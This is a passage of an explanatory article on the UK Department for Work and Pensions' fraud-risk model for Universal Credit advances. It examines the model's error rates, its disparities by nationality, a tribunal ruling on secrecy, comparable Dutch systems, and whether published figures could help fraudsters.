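The last row is unlikely. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances came to between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, which is at most about 8% of the £0.8 billion it paid out. If fraud is about as common by number of requests as by value, no more than about 22% of flags were correct. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate covers money that DWP paid after all its checks and leaves out the fraudulent requests those checks stopped.

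Schofield wrote that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure exactly how many requests are fraudulent. But DWP sends a random sample of low-risk requests to employees, partly to monitor false negatives, so it already collects much of the data it would need for a rough error profile.

The savings may also be too small to justify the model. Trendall calculates that they are at most about £1.6 million a year, and DWP did not answer when PublicTechnology, a sister publication, asked whether this exceeded the model's cost. Schofield replies that improvements in DWP's controls as a whole have prevented far more fraud indirectly. That may be true, since a check can deter people who never appear in the count of rejections. But his evidence is weak, because DWP's estimates of advances fraud, £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024–25, overlap so much that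 the size of any fall is very uncertain.

Trendall expected DWP to describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" later in 2026. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published by the committee on 3 September, concerns that assessment. In October, Ben Spencer, an MP, asked DWP how many claims its AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share of the referrals it had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. DWP gave none of these figures in its reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), but answered that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That is compatible with using the advances model, which refers requests to an employee who decides whether to pay. DWP did not tell Spencer how often the employee agrees with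 the model.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in the UK, asked whether the model used nationality to assess risk. DWP showed it classified information, and IMA (2026) reported that it was satisfied that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". Talbert and others recommend this kind of disclosure to overseers, and it let DWP answer a question that it would not have answered in detail in public. But the disclosure does not explain why the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. A model can produce such a difference without using nationality if it relies on facts that vary with nationality, such as how long someone has lived at an address.

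These questions may soon matter to many more people. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, again with staff making the decisions.

### The tribunal case

The fullest public test of DWP's argument for secrecy began in April 2022, when Jake Hurfurt, a privacy campaigner, asked the department for its data protection impact assessments on the use of AI against fraud. These assessments set out the risks of processing people's data and how the organisation will reduce them. Five fell within the request, including one that covers the advances model. DWP refused to release any, then published redacted versions in 2023 and disclosed further passages during a hearing in May 2024. In March 2026, the First-tier Tribunal dismissed his appeal for the rest in *Jake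 Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026).

Section 31 allows a public body to withhold information that would be likely to hinder the prevention or detection of crime, if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The tribunal decided that both conditions held. It reasoned that criminals would change their behaviour if they knew where DWP was looking, and accepted that they could combine details that look harmless on their own.

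The tribunal declined to give significant weight to DWP's opinion. It also criticised DWP for filling the assessments with material that did not belong in them and for poorly explaining to the public how it used data.

DWP cited two criminal cases as examples of the threat. In one, seven people used stolen identities to claim benefits. In the other, five people used fake documents to make false claims worth £53.9 million between 2016 and 2021. The tribunal noted "no suggestion" in either case that the fraudsters had used data from DWP or knowledge of how it processed data. When DWP rejected a claim, the second group tried again until one succeeded. Secrecy does little against that method, because the fraudsters learn from the decisions themselves.

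The tribunal published a summary of the part of the hearing held in private. One official knew of several cases in which DWP suspected that outsiders had tried to obtain information about its systems for criminal purposes. Another said that criminals exchanged information to use in fraud, but did not know whether this included any non-public information about DWP's systems. Criminals probably want such information, then, but the summary does not show that they have profited from it. Stronger evidence may exist, since both officials said that other teams knew more, and the tribunal gave some of its reasons in a closed decision.

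The officials also disagreed with the common argument for openness that publicity deters fraud. They thought it might deter individuals, but that organised groups would respond to the information as a business would, by adjusting their methods.

Hurfurt had not asked for error rates, and the tribunal did not say whether publishing them would help anyone cheat. It said that most of the redacted text has nothing to do with AI, automated decisions, bias or protected groups, so the public would have learned little about those subjects from its release. The tribunal had to judge the public interest as of May 2022, and it said its decision sets no precedent for later requests. A request for the share of flags that are correct would therefore need a new decision.

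### Two Dutch systems

System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined data from many Dutch public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The state refused to disclose its risk model or indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew them. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. One of its main reasons was that the system was not transparent enough for anyone to verify how it worked or whether it discriminated.

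The British tribunal decided only whether particular passages were exempt from release, while the Dutch court decided whether the state could run such a system with so few safeguards. A government could therefore win a case like Hurfurt's and lose one like the SyRI case on the same facts.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, tested the model for bias and let the journalists examine it. The first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the difference. But when the city tried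 the model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

Amsterdam measured these errors during a pilot and stopped using its model. DWP had used its model for about four years before it published any comparison that named the groups the model flagged more often.

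### Has anyone used the published figures to cheat?

DWP blacked out the group results in the 2024 analysis to prevent gaming, then published similar results a year later. None of DWP's later publications describes fraudsters using them, but this is weak evidence that they didn't, because successful use would be hard to notice. DWP told Spencer that benefit fraud had fallen to 2.2%, from a peak of 3.0% in 2021–22. That figure covers all benefits and reflects many controls, so it cannot show the effect of publishing a few ratios for one model.

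Group results could help a gang that invents or steals identities, because it can choose characteristics, such as age, that people claiming in their own name cannot change. The July 2025 assessment shows that requests from people who report an illness receive 0.37 times as many flags as others, and DWP itself warns that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances. The risk is probably small, since the ratios are averages and do not show which facts the model uses, but it involves the kind of organised fraud that worries DWP most.

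DWP has released those ratios but not the overall false positive rate, which would be safer to publish because it would not help a fraudster choose an identity.

The Dutch systems add little evidence about whether people game fraud models. The SyRI judgment concerned people's rights, and the Smart Check pilot was too short for applicants to learn how to beat the model. DWP can investigate this better because its employees check a random sample of low-risk requests. If fraudsters began to imitate the groups that the model rarely flags, employees should find more fraud in that part of the sample.
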